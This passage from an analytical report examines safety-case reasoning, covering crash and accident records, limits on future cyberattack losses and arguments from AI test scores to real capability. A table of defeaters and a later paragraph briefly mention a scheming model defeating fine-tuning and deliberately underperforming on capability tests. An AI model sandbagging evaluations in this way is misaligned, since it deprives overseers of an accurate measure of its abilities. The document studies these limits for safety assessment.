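Conservative Bayesian inference can reduce the required distance to 69 million miles, but only for an assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target. Few people who doubted the cars would start with that confidence. Bishop and colleagues think it implausible that the complex software of an ordinary road car is faultless, though a simple safety monitor on a truck in a closed mine might be. They suggest using their staged method for the first months of road testing. A developer who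 has 80% prior confidence in a very low accident rate, and wants 90% confidence of no accident during the tests, could run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. Those 13 car-months without an accident would support 39 more, or about four months with nine cars.

Large fleets eventually have accidents, and developers can then compare their crash rates directly with those of human drivers. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, which runs a taxi service in several American cities, published such a comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles. They found 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than they would expect from human drivers over the same distance in those cities. Waymo's figures up to September 2025 cover 127 million miles and show a 91% reduction.

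This is much stronger evidence than a record without deaths would be. At the national average rate, human drivers would cause between one and two deaths in 127 million miles, with about a 28% chance of causing none. Serious injuries are common enough for a real difference to show. But inferring fewer deaths from fewer serious injuries requires the side-claim that the cars do not have rare, unusually deadly failures.

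The comparison also depends on the figures for human drivers. Drivers do not report every minor crash, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing, and the figures have to come from roads like those the taxis use. The software changes over the course of the record, and the taxis keep moving into new places. A good record in Phoenix is relevant to a snowy city, but how relevant depends on how the car handles snow, which the Phoenix record does not show.

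### The Nimrod and the Space Shuttle

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot-air duct. BAE Systems had produced a safety case for the Nimrod a few years before the fire, and Haddon-Cave considered it the best opportunity to find the danger.

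In his view, a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years fatally undermined the safety case. The people involved came to treat it as paperwork. When BAE Systems handed over the safety case, about 40% of the hazards were still open and about 30% were unclassified.

Thirty years of flying is evidence of safety, but the side-claims linking that record to future reliability were weak. The Nimrod entered service in 1969 and received its refuelling equipment only in the 1980s, so the earlier flights could not show that refuelling was safe. In 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod without causing a crash, a warning that a record of crashes alone would leave out.

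The assumption also made the safety case nearly worthless as additional evidence. The safety case was meant to examine the design for faults, which could have supplied a prior independent of the flying record. But the analysts relied on that record to decide how hard to look, so they in effect used the same evidence twice.

Richard Feynman had objected to similar reasoning in 1986, while serving on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the Shuttle's booster rockets on several earlier flights, and officials treated the safe return of those flights as a reason to accept the damage again. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort before the second. Some NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight. Feynman pointed out that, at that rate,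 NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Challenger's last flight was the Shuttle programme's 25th. By the 3/n rule, the 24 earlier flights supported an upper limit of about 1 in 8 on the probability of losing a flight. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would have required 300,000 flights, or extremely strong prior confidence from another source. The programme eventually flew 135 missions and lost two, a rate of about 1 in 68.

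By Feynman's reasoning, the earlier flights with eroded seals also belonged in the record as failures of the seals. Officials had spoken of a safety factor of three because gas had eroded a seal by only a third of its radius. Feynman replied that engineers had not designed the seals to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through the first time traffic crosses, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The operational profile changed too, because Challenger took off on a colder morning than any earlier Shuttle, and cold rubber seals a joint less well.

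## From past incident losses to a limit on future losses

In a reliability record, every failure counts the same, but losses differ in size, and the next one can be larger than all the earlier ones combined. The analyst with the cyberattack records therefore needs a theory of both how often losses happen and how large they can get to conclude that no new type of attack carried out with AI will cost more than $1 billion in a week.

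### Where the seven days come from

Barrett and colleagues used this step in a larger argument that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Nobody can test a model's ability to help with attacks that nobody has thought of, so the developer watches for new attacks and withdraws the model if one appears. The argument allows one day to detect a new type of attack, five days to revise the safety case and one day to take the system offline. If these steps follow one another without delay, attackers can use the model for at most seven more days. The developer then has to argue for an upper limit on the harm in those seven days, and starts from the subclaim that no past novel attack caused a loss of more than $1 billion in the seven days after its detection.

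The side-claim that connects these past losses to future harm refers to an external theory. Barrett and colleagues call all the details hypothetical and the argument incomplete, and they suggest a further defeater, which is that the argument considers only monetary harm. It would therefore be unfair to fault them for not proving the limit. But a real developer could easily write the same step, so it matters what the theory would have to contain.

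Two problems are apparent without looking up any losses. First, the two claims count seven days from different starting points. The developer's seven days start when the attack appears and include one day for detecting it. The seven days in the loss record start at detection, so the record omits everything lost before then.

The other problem is the word "novel". *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which supplied the outline of the argument, defines novel attacks as new forms of AI-enabled attack that do not resemble known ones, and notes that no release of a language model had led to any up to 2024. By that definition, the subclaim that no historic novel attack has cost $1 billion is true only because there have been no such attacks. To learn anything from history, the analyst has to read "novel" as "new in type at the time" and look at attacks that people carried out without AI.

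### What large attacks have cost

Two attacks in 2017 put the subclaim in doubt. WannaCry, in May, was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. It encrypted files and demanded a ransom. NotPetya, in June, looked similar but simply destroyed data. Russian military intelligence had planted it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread from there to companies around the world. In *Wired* in 2018, the journalist Andy Greenberg gave estimates of the losses of $4 billion to $8 billion for WannaCry and reported a White House estimate of $10 billion for NotPetya. He also listed individual companies' losses to NotPetya, including about $870 million at the drug maker Merck and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk.

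None of these figures covers exactly seven days. But NotPetya exceeds the limit if more than a tenth of its damage occurred in the first week. That seems likely, since the malware spread within hours and Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days.

An author could still defend the subclaim by denying that these attacks were novel, since both exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March 2017. Another author could call both novel because nobody had seen ransomware or a compromised software update cause damage on that scale. The author therefore has to define "novel" before looking at the losses, or they will tend to choose a definition that makes the subclaim true.

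The 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shows how much a limit based on past losses depends on the period they cover. The attack stopped production for about five weeks from 1 September. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades attacks by their cost, estimated the loss at £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, with £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) most likely, as Retail Systems reported in *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'*.

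Computer Weekly's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre plans expansion in US* (2026) describes how the centre made this estimate. Four to six people, led by two actuaries, worked on it full time for over a month. They used public data and talked to suppliers because the company could not comment, and five experts then tested the result in a half-day workshop. The estimate includes losses at about 5,000 other businesses. Spread evenly over the shutdown, it comes to £380 million a week, or about $500 million. Retail Systems also mentions a financial analysts' estimate of only £50 million a week, which probably covers the carmaker alone. On either figure, losses in the first week were under the limit, although the attack cost far more than $1 billion in total.

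The largest attack of 2026 took much less time. On 29 October hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Most of the theft took about 20 minutes, according to *Hackers steal $6.3bn from Binance in record heist blamed on North Korea* (2026). Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, leaving a loss of about $3.4 billion, more than twice the $1.5 billion stolen from Bybit, another exchange, in February 2025.

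Applied literally, the subclaim's clause about detection could exclude most of the loss from the biggest cryptocurrency theft in history. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) gives the exchange's account. In June Binance's security team noticed that an engineer had installed tampered software, and replaced his computer. In September the attackers tricked another employee with a fake job interview. On 20 October they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two more engineers' devices, and nine days later they emptied the wallets. If "detection" means the discovery in June, the seven days ended about four months before the theft, and the loss that counts is zero. If it means noticing the theft itself, much of the money may already have gone by then.

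| Attack | Estimated loss | Time it took | Over $1 billion in a week? | New type of attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | $4–8 billion | Spread within hours | Probably | Arguably |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | Spread within hours, with weeks of recovery | Probably | Arguably |
| Bybit, 2025 | $1.5 billion | A single theft | Yes | Arguably, since it came through a supplier's software |
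| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | About $2.5 billion | Five-week shutdown | Probably not | Apparently not |
| Binance, 2026 | $6.3 billion before recoveries | Mostly about 20 minutes | Yes | Mostly not, apart from the use of the AI tool |

### What the side-claim has to include

Even if an author finds a definition of "novel" that makes the subclaim true, the record of past incidents must be complete, monetary loss must be an adequate measure of the harm, and AI must not make attacks more damaging. The seven-day limit adds another side-claim, that the harm stops when the developer withdraws the model.

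A complete record is unlikely, because victims have reasons to keep quiet and, as *Safety case template for frontier AI* points out, governments may keep methods of attack secret for national security. Near misses are even harder to find, but they matter because losses can stay under a limit through luck. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, and a record of losses would include none of them. In October 2026 the British government said it would look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026).

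A list of attacks also leaves out accidents that show how much damage is possible. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) cites the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024. The update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. An attacker who controlled the same update system could presumably have done at least as much damage.

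Money is a poor measure of some of the most serious attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 10 Cyber-Attacks of 2026* (2026) includes two examples. In February 2026, ransomware took the University of Mississippi Medical Center's systems offline for nine days, and the centre cancelled outpatient surgery. In August, malicious software disrupted the routing of emergency calls in a Californian city of 30,000 people. A death caused by a delayed ambulance would add almost nothing to a total in dollars. For their review, Barrett and colleagues defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Under that definition, the subclaim about past losses covers only financial loss, one of the three kinds of harm in the parent claim.

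The claim about withdrawal fails for openly released models, since anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. Taking a model offline does not undo an attack, even if the model runs only on the developer's computers. Jaguar Land Rover's factories would have stayed shut even if the attackers had lost their tools, and the Binance theft would have been over before anyone began to revise a safety case. Attackers can also keep any malicious software that the model has already written for them.

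### How often a new loss breaks the record

The remaining side-claim is that AI-enabled attacks do no more damage than past ones. Suppose for now that it holds in a strong form, so that future losses behave exactly like past ones. Statisticians call losses exchangeable if every ordering of the same losses is equally likely.

A simple rule follows. Take n past losses and the next k, and assume that no two are equal. The largest of all n + k losses is equally likely to be in any position, so the chance that it is among the next k is

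k / (n + k).

After 30 attacks, the chance that one of the next 10 will cost more than any of those 30 is 10/40, or 25%. This calculation doesn't assume anything about how the losses are distributed, so it works equally well for flood heights and for cyberattacks.

An author who wants a claim about $1 billion, rather than about the previous record, can use the method behind the 3/n limit. Let p be the chance that a new attack costs more than $1 billion, and suppose that all 30 past attacks cost less. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, which is about 9.5%. With p at that limit, the chance that at least one of the next 10 attacks exceeds $1 billion is

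1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.05^(10/30) ≈ 63%.

The 25% is a prediction, and Bayesian inference with a uniform prior on p gives nearly the same figure, 24%. The 63% is the highest chance that the record doesn't rule out at 95% confidence, which is closer to what a safety argument needs. Reducing the 25% to 5% would take a record of 190 past attacks, and reducing the 63% to 5% would take 584. It would be hard to list even 30 attacks that were of a new type when they happened.

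Cryptocurrency thefts allow a rough check on exchangeability. Crypto Valley Journal's *Binance hit by record USD 6.3 billion hack* lists nine thefts of more than $300 million. The victims, in date order, were Mt. Gox, Coincheck, Poly Network, Wormhole, Ronin, BNB Chain, Bybit, Bitget and Binance. At the end of 2024 an analyst would have known the first six, all well under $1 billion. The rule would have given a one in three chance that at least one of the next three would set a record, and two did.

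If losses are exchangeable, records should become rarer as the list grows. The i-th loss is the largest so far with probability 1/i, so nine losses should include 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9, or about 2.8, records on average. The list has five records if Ronin lost $540 million, as Khaleej Times' *Binance hack 2026* (2026) reports, and six at the higher figure in Crypto Valley Journal. Exchangeable losses would produce five or more records about one time in 13, so five is weak evidence of a trend. The list also omits some thefts of similar size, such as the 2022 theft from the exchange FTX.

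The apparent trend also depends on the unit of measurement. Mt. Gox reported losing about 850,000 bitcoins, then worth at most $500 million. At the price just after the Binance theft, they would be worth about $65 billion, making the oldest theft on the list the largest by a factor of ten. Much of the growth in dollar losses therefore comes from the rising value of what there is to steal, and an analyst who ignored this would wrongly attribute all the growth to the attackers.

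### Heavy tails

The record rule gives the chance of a larger loss but not how much larger it might be. For that, the analyst needs to know the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly losses become rarer as they get bigger. Human heights have a thin tail, so nobody will ever be twice as tall as the tallest person alive. Many kinds of financial loss have a heavy tail, in which the chance of a loss above x falls roughly as a power of x:

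P(loss > x) = (x/m)^(−α), for x above some minimum m.

α is the tail index. Losses above $10 billion are a tenth as common as losses above $1 billion if α is 1, and a hundredth as common if α is 2. When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average. The average of the recorded losses then tends to keep growing as the record gets longer, because occasionally one loss exceeds all earlier losses combined.

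Under this formula, a loss that breaks the record exceeds r times the old record with probability r^(−α). The Binance theft was about 4.2 times the size of the Bybit theft. About 6% of new records would be a jump that large if α = 2, and 24% if α = 1. A developer who prepares for a loss slightly above the previous worst case is therefore assuming a thin tail, perhaps without realising it.

Statisticians often estimate the tail by the peaks-over-threshold method. They choose a high threshold u, discard every loss below it and study by how much the rest exceed it. A theorem from the 1970s justifies this. For a very wide range of distributions, if the threshold is high enough, the excess follows approximately a generalised Pareto distribution:

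P(loss − u > y, given loss > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ means a heavy tail with index 1/ξ, and a negative ξ means that losses have an upper limit. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ). Suppose that both u and σ are $100 million. The chance that a loss above $100 million also exceeds $1 billion is then as follows:

| Shape ξ | Tail index α | Chance of exceeding $1 billion |
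|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (exponential tail) | 1 in 8,100 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 in 30 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 10 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 1 in 6 |

The theorem gives the formula, but the shape parameter ξ has to be estimated from the data. With N losses above the threshold, the standard error of the usual estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√N. If ten losses give an estimate of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.47, so a shape near 0 or near 1 fits the data almost as well. Ten losses are therefore too few to distinguish a 1 in 8,100 chance of a very large loss from a 1 in 10 chance. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 225 losses above the threshold. Lowering the threshold adds only ordinary losses, and the theorem applies only far out in the tail.

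### Estimates from cyber losses

Studies of real incidents mostly find heavy tails, but they disagree about how heavy the tails are and whether they are changing. Many count stolen records instead of money, because American states require companies to disclose breaches of personal data. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette, 2010) estimated a tail index of about 0.7 for the number of identities lost in a breach, which is low enough for the average to be infinite. *Hype and Heavy Tails* (Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest, 2016) analysed a decade of American breaches and found that they had become neither larger nor more frequent. It also found that a lognormal distribution fitted their sizes well. A lognormal distribution has a long tail too, but it falls off faster than any power law.

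*The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches and the Erosion of Privacy*, published the same year by Spencer Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, reached the opposite conclusion about the trend. In their model the tail index fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, so the largest breaches accounted for a growing share of the records lost. They also inferred that a breach could expose at most about 200 million records, and expected this maximum to grow by half over five years. Later in 2016 Yahoo revealed two breaches, one affecting 500 million accounts and the other a billion, which it later revised to three billion. Both had happened by 2014, within the period the study covered. The method was reasonable and the data were the best available, but the largest breaches were missing because Yahoo had not yet disclosed them.

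The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2024 found that most direct financial losses reported by firms are around $0.5 million. It put extreme losses at $2.5 billion, more than four times the 2017 figure. In *What Are the Actual Costs of Cyber Risk Events?*, Eling and Wirfs (2019) applied the peaks-over-threshold method to losses in an operational risk database and had to model everyday losses separately from extreme ones. *The Drivers Of Cyber Risk*, a Bank for International Settlements study of more than 100,000 incidents, found higher costs when an incident affected several organisations at once. Firms that used cloud services had lower costs, especially in small incidents, but the study concludes that dependence on a few large cloud providers probably makes the most extreme losses worse. Because a change can lower the average loss while making a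 catastrophe more likely, an analyst cannot infer from a lower average that the risk of extreme losses has fallen.

### When the attackers change

The argument so far depends on future attacks resembling past ones. By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI had changed who could attack and how often. *AISN #84*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, collected reports from October of that year. One criminal had used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies, and Microsoft described a hacker who used an AI tool to automate attacks on hundreds of organisations. Google's researchers found that AI had doubled the monthly number of publicly disclosed software flaws during the year.

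Reuters asked 16 security, technology and insurance firms about the same month. Most reported sharp increases in breaches, often between 30% and 100%, according to *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). LB.ua's Ukrainian summary of the survey, *Компанії з кібербезпеки відмовляють жертвам хакерів через різке зростання ШІ-атак* (2026), adds that Sophos and Huntress saw no rise in cases. At Rapid7, incidents rose by 41%, but the number of critical ones stayed level.

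More attacks weaken the limit on future losses even if each attack is no worse than before. Suppose an analyst expected 10 attacks of a new type over the coming years and AI doubles that to 20. With 30 past attacks on record, the chance that at least one future attack causes a larger loss than any of them rises from 25% to 40%. The highest chance of a loss above $1 billion that is consistent with those 30 attacks rises from 63% to 86%.

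The evidence on severity is thinner. IBM (2026), which sells security software, found that breaches involving AI cost $6 million on average, against $4.99 million for all breaches. The figures come from interviews at more than 600 organisations (Help Net Security, *Data breach cost 2026 averaged $4.99 million, AI attacks ran higher*, 2026). The difference suggests that AI makes a typical breach somewhat more expensive, although it could also arise because attackers use AI mainly against richer targets. We can learn almost nothing from these averages about losses 200 times as large.

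AI can also make losses happen together. In October 2026, researchers using AI found a way to attack PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of the websites whose server language is known. Maintainers issued a fix, and many sites went offline until they had installed it. If criminals had found the flaws first and used them everywhere at once, an insurer would have faced thousands of claims with a single cause. The record rule treats attacks as independent draws, so it does not account for one flaw causing many small losses that add up to a very large one.

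An analyst can add a trend to a statistical model, as Wheatley and colleagues did, but then has to assume that the trend will continue. This is risky because attackers look for whatever defenders have not prepared for. The method for reusing evidence after conditions change, which turned 1,000 winter driving situations into the equivalent of about 120 in summer, at least makes the assumption explicit. If 30 past attacks were discounted as heavily, they would count as about four, and the chance that one of the next 10 would break the record would rise to about 71%. This is only an illustration, because that discount relied on 90% confidence that the new conditions were no worse, and few people could claim that much confidence about attackers with AI.

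### The case for historical data, and a claim it can support

The best argument for relying on past loss records is that AI has so far increased the number of capable attackers more than the worst damage an attacker can do. *What happened in Black October?* (Wilson, 2026) finds no radical shift in the scale of damage, but it does find that unskilled hackers can now do serious harm. Adam Meyers, of the security company CrowdStrike, says that AI has not produced new paths of attack. If they are right, AI is bringing weak attackers up to the level of strong ones, who have been active for decades, so past attacks by governments would be a fair guide to what many more people will soon be able to do. Defenders of the records can also argue that expert forecasts are not obviously better, since experts on catastrophic attacks rarely find out whether they were right.

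This is a good reason to study past attacks, but it undermines the $1 billion limit. The strong attackers whose record is supposed to be informative include those behind the NotPetya and Binance attacks. If their record is used to show what AI will make possible, it must also be counted when setting the limit. The defence also describes AI as it was in 2026, while a safety case has to cover models that may be more capable.

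Some limits on loss do not depend on the attacker. A thief can't take more from an exchange than its connected wallets hold. Binance appears to have divided its assets among several systems so that one break-in could reach only some of them, but the reachable part was still worth $6.3 billion. An exchange that kept less than $1 billion within reach of any one system, and could show that the systems did not share a weakness, could claim that a single break-in would lose less than $1 billion, whether or not the attacker used AI. That claim would rest on a theory of the target and how damage spreads, which a developer would have to apply to each important kind of target.

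Insurers already combine this kind of reasoning with records. Mican's *What recent cyber incidents really taught us about cyber catastrophe risk* explains that Moody's, which sells models of cyber risk, studies how real incidents might have turned out differently. Attacks that spread from a few organisations to thousands are rare, so its analysts ask how far a contained attack could have spread. Experts can also consider attacks that have not happened. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says the attacks prepared by the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon would fall in the highest category of the Cyber Monitoring Centre's scale. Computer Weekly puts the potential damage at over £5 billion. Such scenarios depend on judgement, but they can include capabilities and targets that no past attack involved.

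The historical record alone supports a much weaker claim than the original. Suppose an analyst fixes a definition of "novel" in advance and finds 30 attacks that meet it, two of which, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost more than $1 billion in their first week. If the attacks are independent and equally likely to exceed that loss, the analyst can claim with 95% confidence that no more than one in five attacks of this kind causes recorded financial losses above $1 billion within seven days of its start. This claim covers only attacks by the old attackers, counts only financial losses, and measures the seven days from the start of the attack. A developer could extend it to AI-enabled attacks for a short period, with the explicit side-claim that they are no more damaging, and withdraw the extension if new losses began to exceed those in the record. A one in five limit is too weak to justify deploying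 a dangerous system, so a developer who wants a stronger claim needs evidence about what the particular model can do.

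## From AI test scores to real-world capability

Developers cannot let people attack a real power grid to test whether a model would help them, so they give the model smaller, safer tasks and argue from its scores to what it could do in the world. If the scores are low enough, they can argue that the model could not cause serious harm even without safeguards, which is called an inability argument. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Arthur Goemans and colleagues work through an inability argument for cyberattacks. They found only sketches in earlier papers on frontier AI, so theirs is the first template to set out a full argument in detail.

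The template covers novel attacks separately, through the monitoring and withdrawal that support the seven-day limit on losses. The developer relies on tests for known kinds of attack.

### Five claims and the links between them

From the bottom up, this part of the template contains five main claims:

1. Score: the model scored below a certain threshold in a test.
2. Test setting: the model cannot exceed that threshold in this setting, even with good prompts and tools.
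3. Proxy task: the model cannot exceed the threshold on these tasks in any realistic setting.
4. Risk model: the model cannot help a certain kind of attacker to do a certain kind of harm to a certain kind of target.
5. Acceptable risk: the model poses no unacceptable risk from known kinds of cyberattack.

Each of the four links between these claims replaces one claim with a different one, so each needs a side-claim. Some links also split a claim into parts, because there are several settings, tasks and risk models. Goemans and colleagues put no number on "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test scores to a numerical limit on risk.

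In the template's main example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, has $1,000 and several weeks to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The model provides uplift if it raises this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. Developers can limit testing to the combinations of attacker, method and target that require the least sophisticated abilities. They reason that a model that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with anything harder.

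The side-claim is that the developer has found the easiest risk models and that whatever is easy for people is also easy for the model. The second part is doubtful, because a model might be too unreliable to guide a beginner through an attack and still save an expert weeks of reading code. Uplift is also defined as moving an attacker up a skill tier, so a model that lets a skilled criminal attack a hundred companies instead of one counts as providing no uplift. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that later work should cover the number of attacks as well as the skill behind them. The omission had become a serious gap by October 2026, when one criminal had used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies.

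The template uses capture-the-flag challenges as proxy tasks, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. These are easy to grade, since the model either finds the string or does not. The developer needs one set of challenges for finding flaws and another for exploiting them. The side-claim is that the tasks are representative and the thresholds match real attackers. To set a threshold, testers must measure how well people of each tier do without AI. Suppose real apprentices would solve 30% of the challenges, but the testers recruit unusually good ones who solve 45%. A model could then lift a data analyst to the level of a real apprentice and still stay under the threshold.

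Testers can let the model work alone or with occasional hints from a person, or they can give it to people and measure how much it helps them. The right setups depend on how attackers would use the model. For example, a technically skilled attacker might build an agent that does more than they could do by chatting with the model.

Finally, a low score shows that a model lacks a capability only if the testers made an adequate effort to elicit it. The most demanding elicitation involves trying many prompts, giving the model tools such as a web browser, and fine-tuning it on examples of success. Ideally, testers continue until no known technique would predictably improve the score by much. Less effort is enough if the attacker in the risk model is a beginner. Techniques also improve after release, so Buhl and colleagues include a safety margin in their sketch of a safety case. The margin allows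 for a year of expected progress in prompting and in the software around the model, and the developer must write a new case once it is used up.

Goemans and colleagues list these defeaters for the four links:

| Link | Side-claim | Defeaters in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Risk models to acceptable risk | The developer chose the easiest risk models | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
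| Proxy tasks to a risk model | The tasks are representative and the thresholds match real attackers | Evaluators have an incentive to choose tasks that the model does badly; combined scores may miss how abilities interact |
| Test settings to a proxy task | The settings cover the ways an attacker would use the model | None listed |
| Score to a test setting | Elicitation was adequate | Other people may keep better techniques to themselves; a state may have better training data; fine-tuning may fail to bring out a hidden ability; a sudden jump in ability may let a scheming model defeat fine-tuning |

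They add that, with novel attacks, harm may come faster than anyone can respond, and companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. The template also assumes, without evidence, that poor elicitation and deliberate underperformance are the only important causes of a misleadingly low score.

### Tests that are easier than the real thing

The side-claims in an inability argument need to establish only that any model capable of the real task would also pass the test. The converse need not hold, so the test can be much easier than the real task. For example, someone who cannot open a toy safe presumably cannot open a bank safe. The argument fails if the test is harder than the real task in some respect, or if the model could have done better on the test than it did.

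A model that solves a simplified puzzle may still be unable to attack a real company, so passing a test can be weak evidence of ability even when failing it would be good evidence of inability. Most of the research on whether test scores carry over to real-world capability concerns models that pass.

### What benchmarks measure

Few benchmarks come with much evidence about what their scores mean. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, found 445 that introduced benchmarks for language models, and divided them among 29 expert reviewers. The reviewers looked for signs of construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. Some evidence of it appeared in 53.4% of the papers, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks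 used complete real-world tasks. Two people reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

A benchmark can mislead even if every question is sound. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that students sit without calculators. The contest's writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's finding that results can also change with the format of the questions and the order of the answer options.

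One way to check a benchmark is to compare it with others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes two criteria from psychology. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and a test should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). In the simplest mathematical version,

score = a + b × ability + error,

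where a and b depend on the benchmark, and nobody can observe the ability directly. If the errors on different benchmarks are unrelated, many scores together give a good estimate of the ability they share. But agreement between benchmarks does not show that this is the ability that matters. If every cybersecurity benchmark left out alert defenders, for example, the scores could agree perfectly and still say little about attacks on well-guarded networks.

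What a score means also depends on how testers count attempts. A model must succeed nearly every time to be left unsupervised, but an attacker who can retry needs only one success. In an inability argument, a single-try score may therefore understate what an attacker could do with the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completely took over a simulated network in three out of ten attempts. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

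### Trials with programmers

Early experiments suggested that AI would make programmers much faster. In one, programmers built a simple web server 56% faster with AI help. But the task was artificial, and similar tasks probably appear often in the models' training data.

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied real work instead in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Their 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and listed 246 tasks that needed doing. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI.

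Becker and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to other settings, since these developers knew their large, demanding projects extremely well. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%. Both groups had detailed information about the study and still got the direction of the effect wrong. These errors matter at least as much for the template as the result itself, because the template lets a developer support the choice of proxy tasks with expert judgement.

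In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reports that task time with AI changed by −18% for the original developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The data therefore leave out the tasks on which AI helps most.

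Asking people directly avoids that problem but relies on their own estimates of how much AI helps them, which the developers in the first trial got wrong. In a survey of AI users by METR (2026), published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work, perhaps because they knew how wrong those developers had been.

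### Trials in biology

Two studies from February 2026 measured how much AI helps novices in biology, one on computer tasks and the other in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy on computer tasks from about 5% to over 17%. This is an increase by a factor of about three and a half; the paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. On several benchmarks, novices with AI scored close to or above the AI working alone. A developer who tests only the model may therefore underestimate what a person can do with it.

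*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete practical tasks without human guidance. Together, the tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. All participants could use the internet, and 77 of them could also use leading AI models from three companies, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

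AI was of some use. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and people with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. But the models often gave wrong answers when people asked which materials to order, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A benchmark of biological knowledge does not measure manual skill or a beginner's ability to recognise a wrong answer.

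This result does not justify an inability claim. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The success rate with AI could be anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate (95% confidence interval). When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, again with an upper limit of about 2.6. To rely on this trial, a developer would have to argue that a 2.6-fold increase was acceptable and that later models help no more than those of mid-2025. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, so a trial of this kind may well be out of date by the time anyone can cite it.

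### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, to use in securing their software. The company described a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, the two abilities that the template's proxy tasks measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in June and reached a different conclusion about each.

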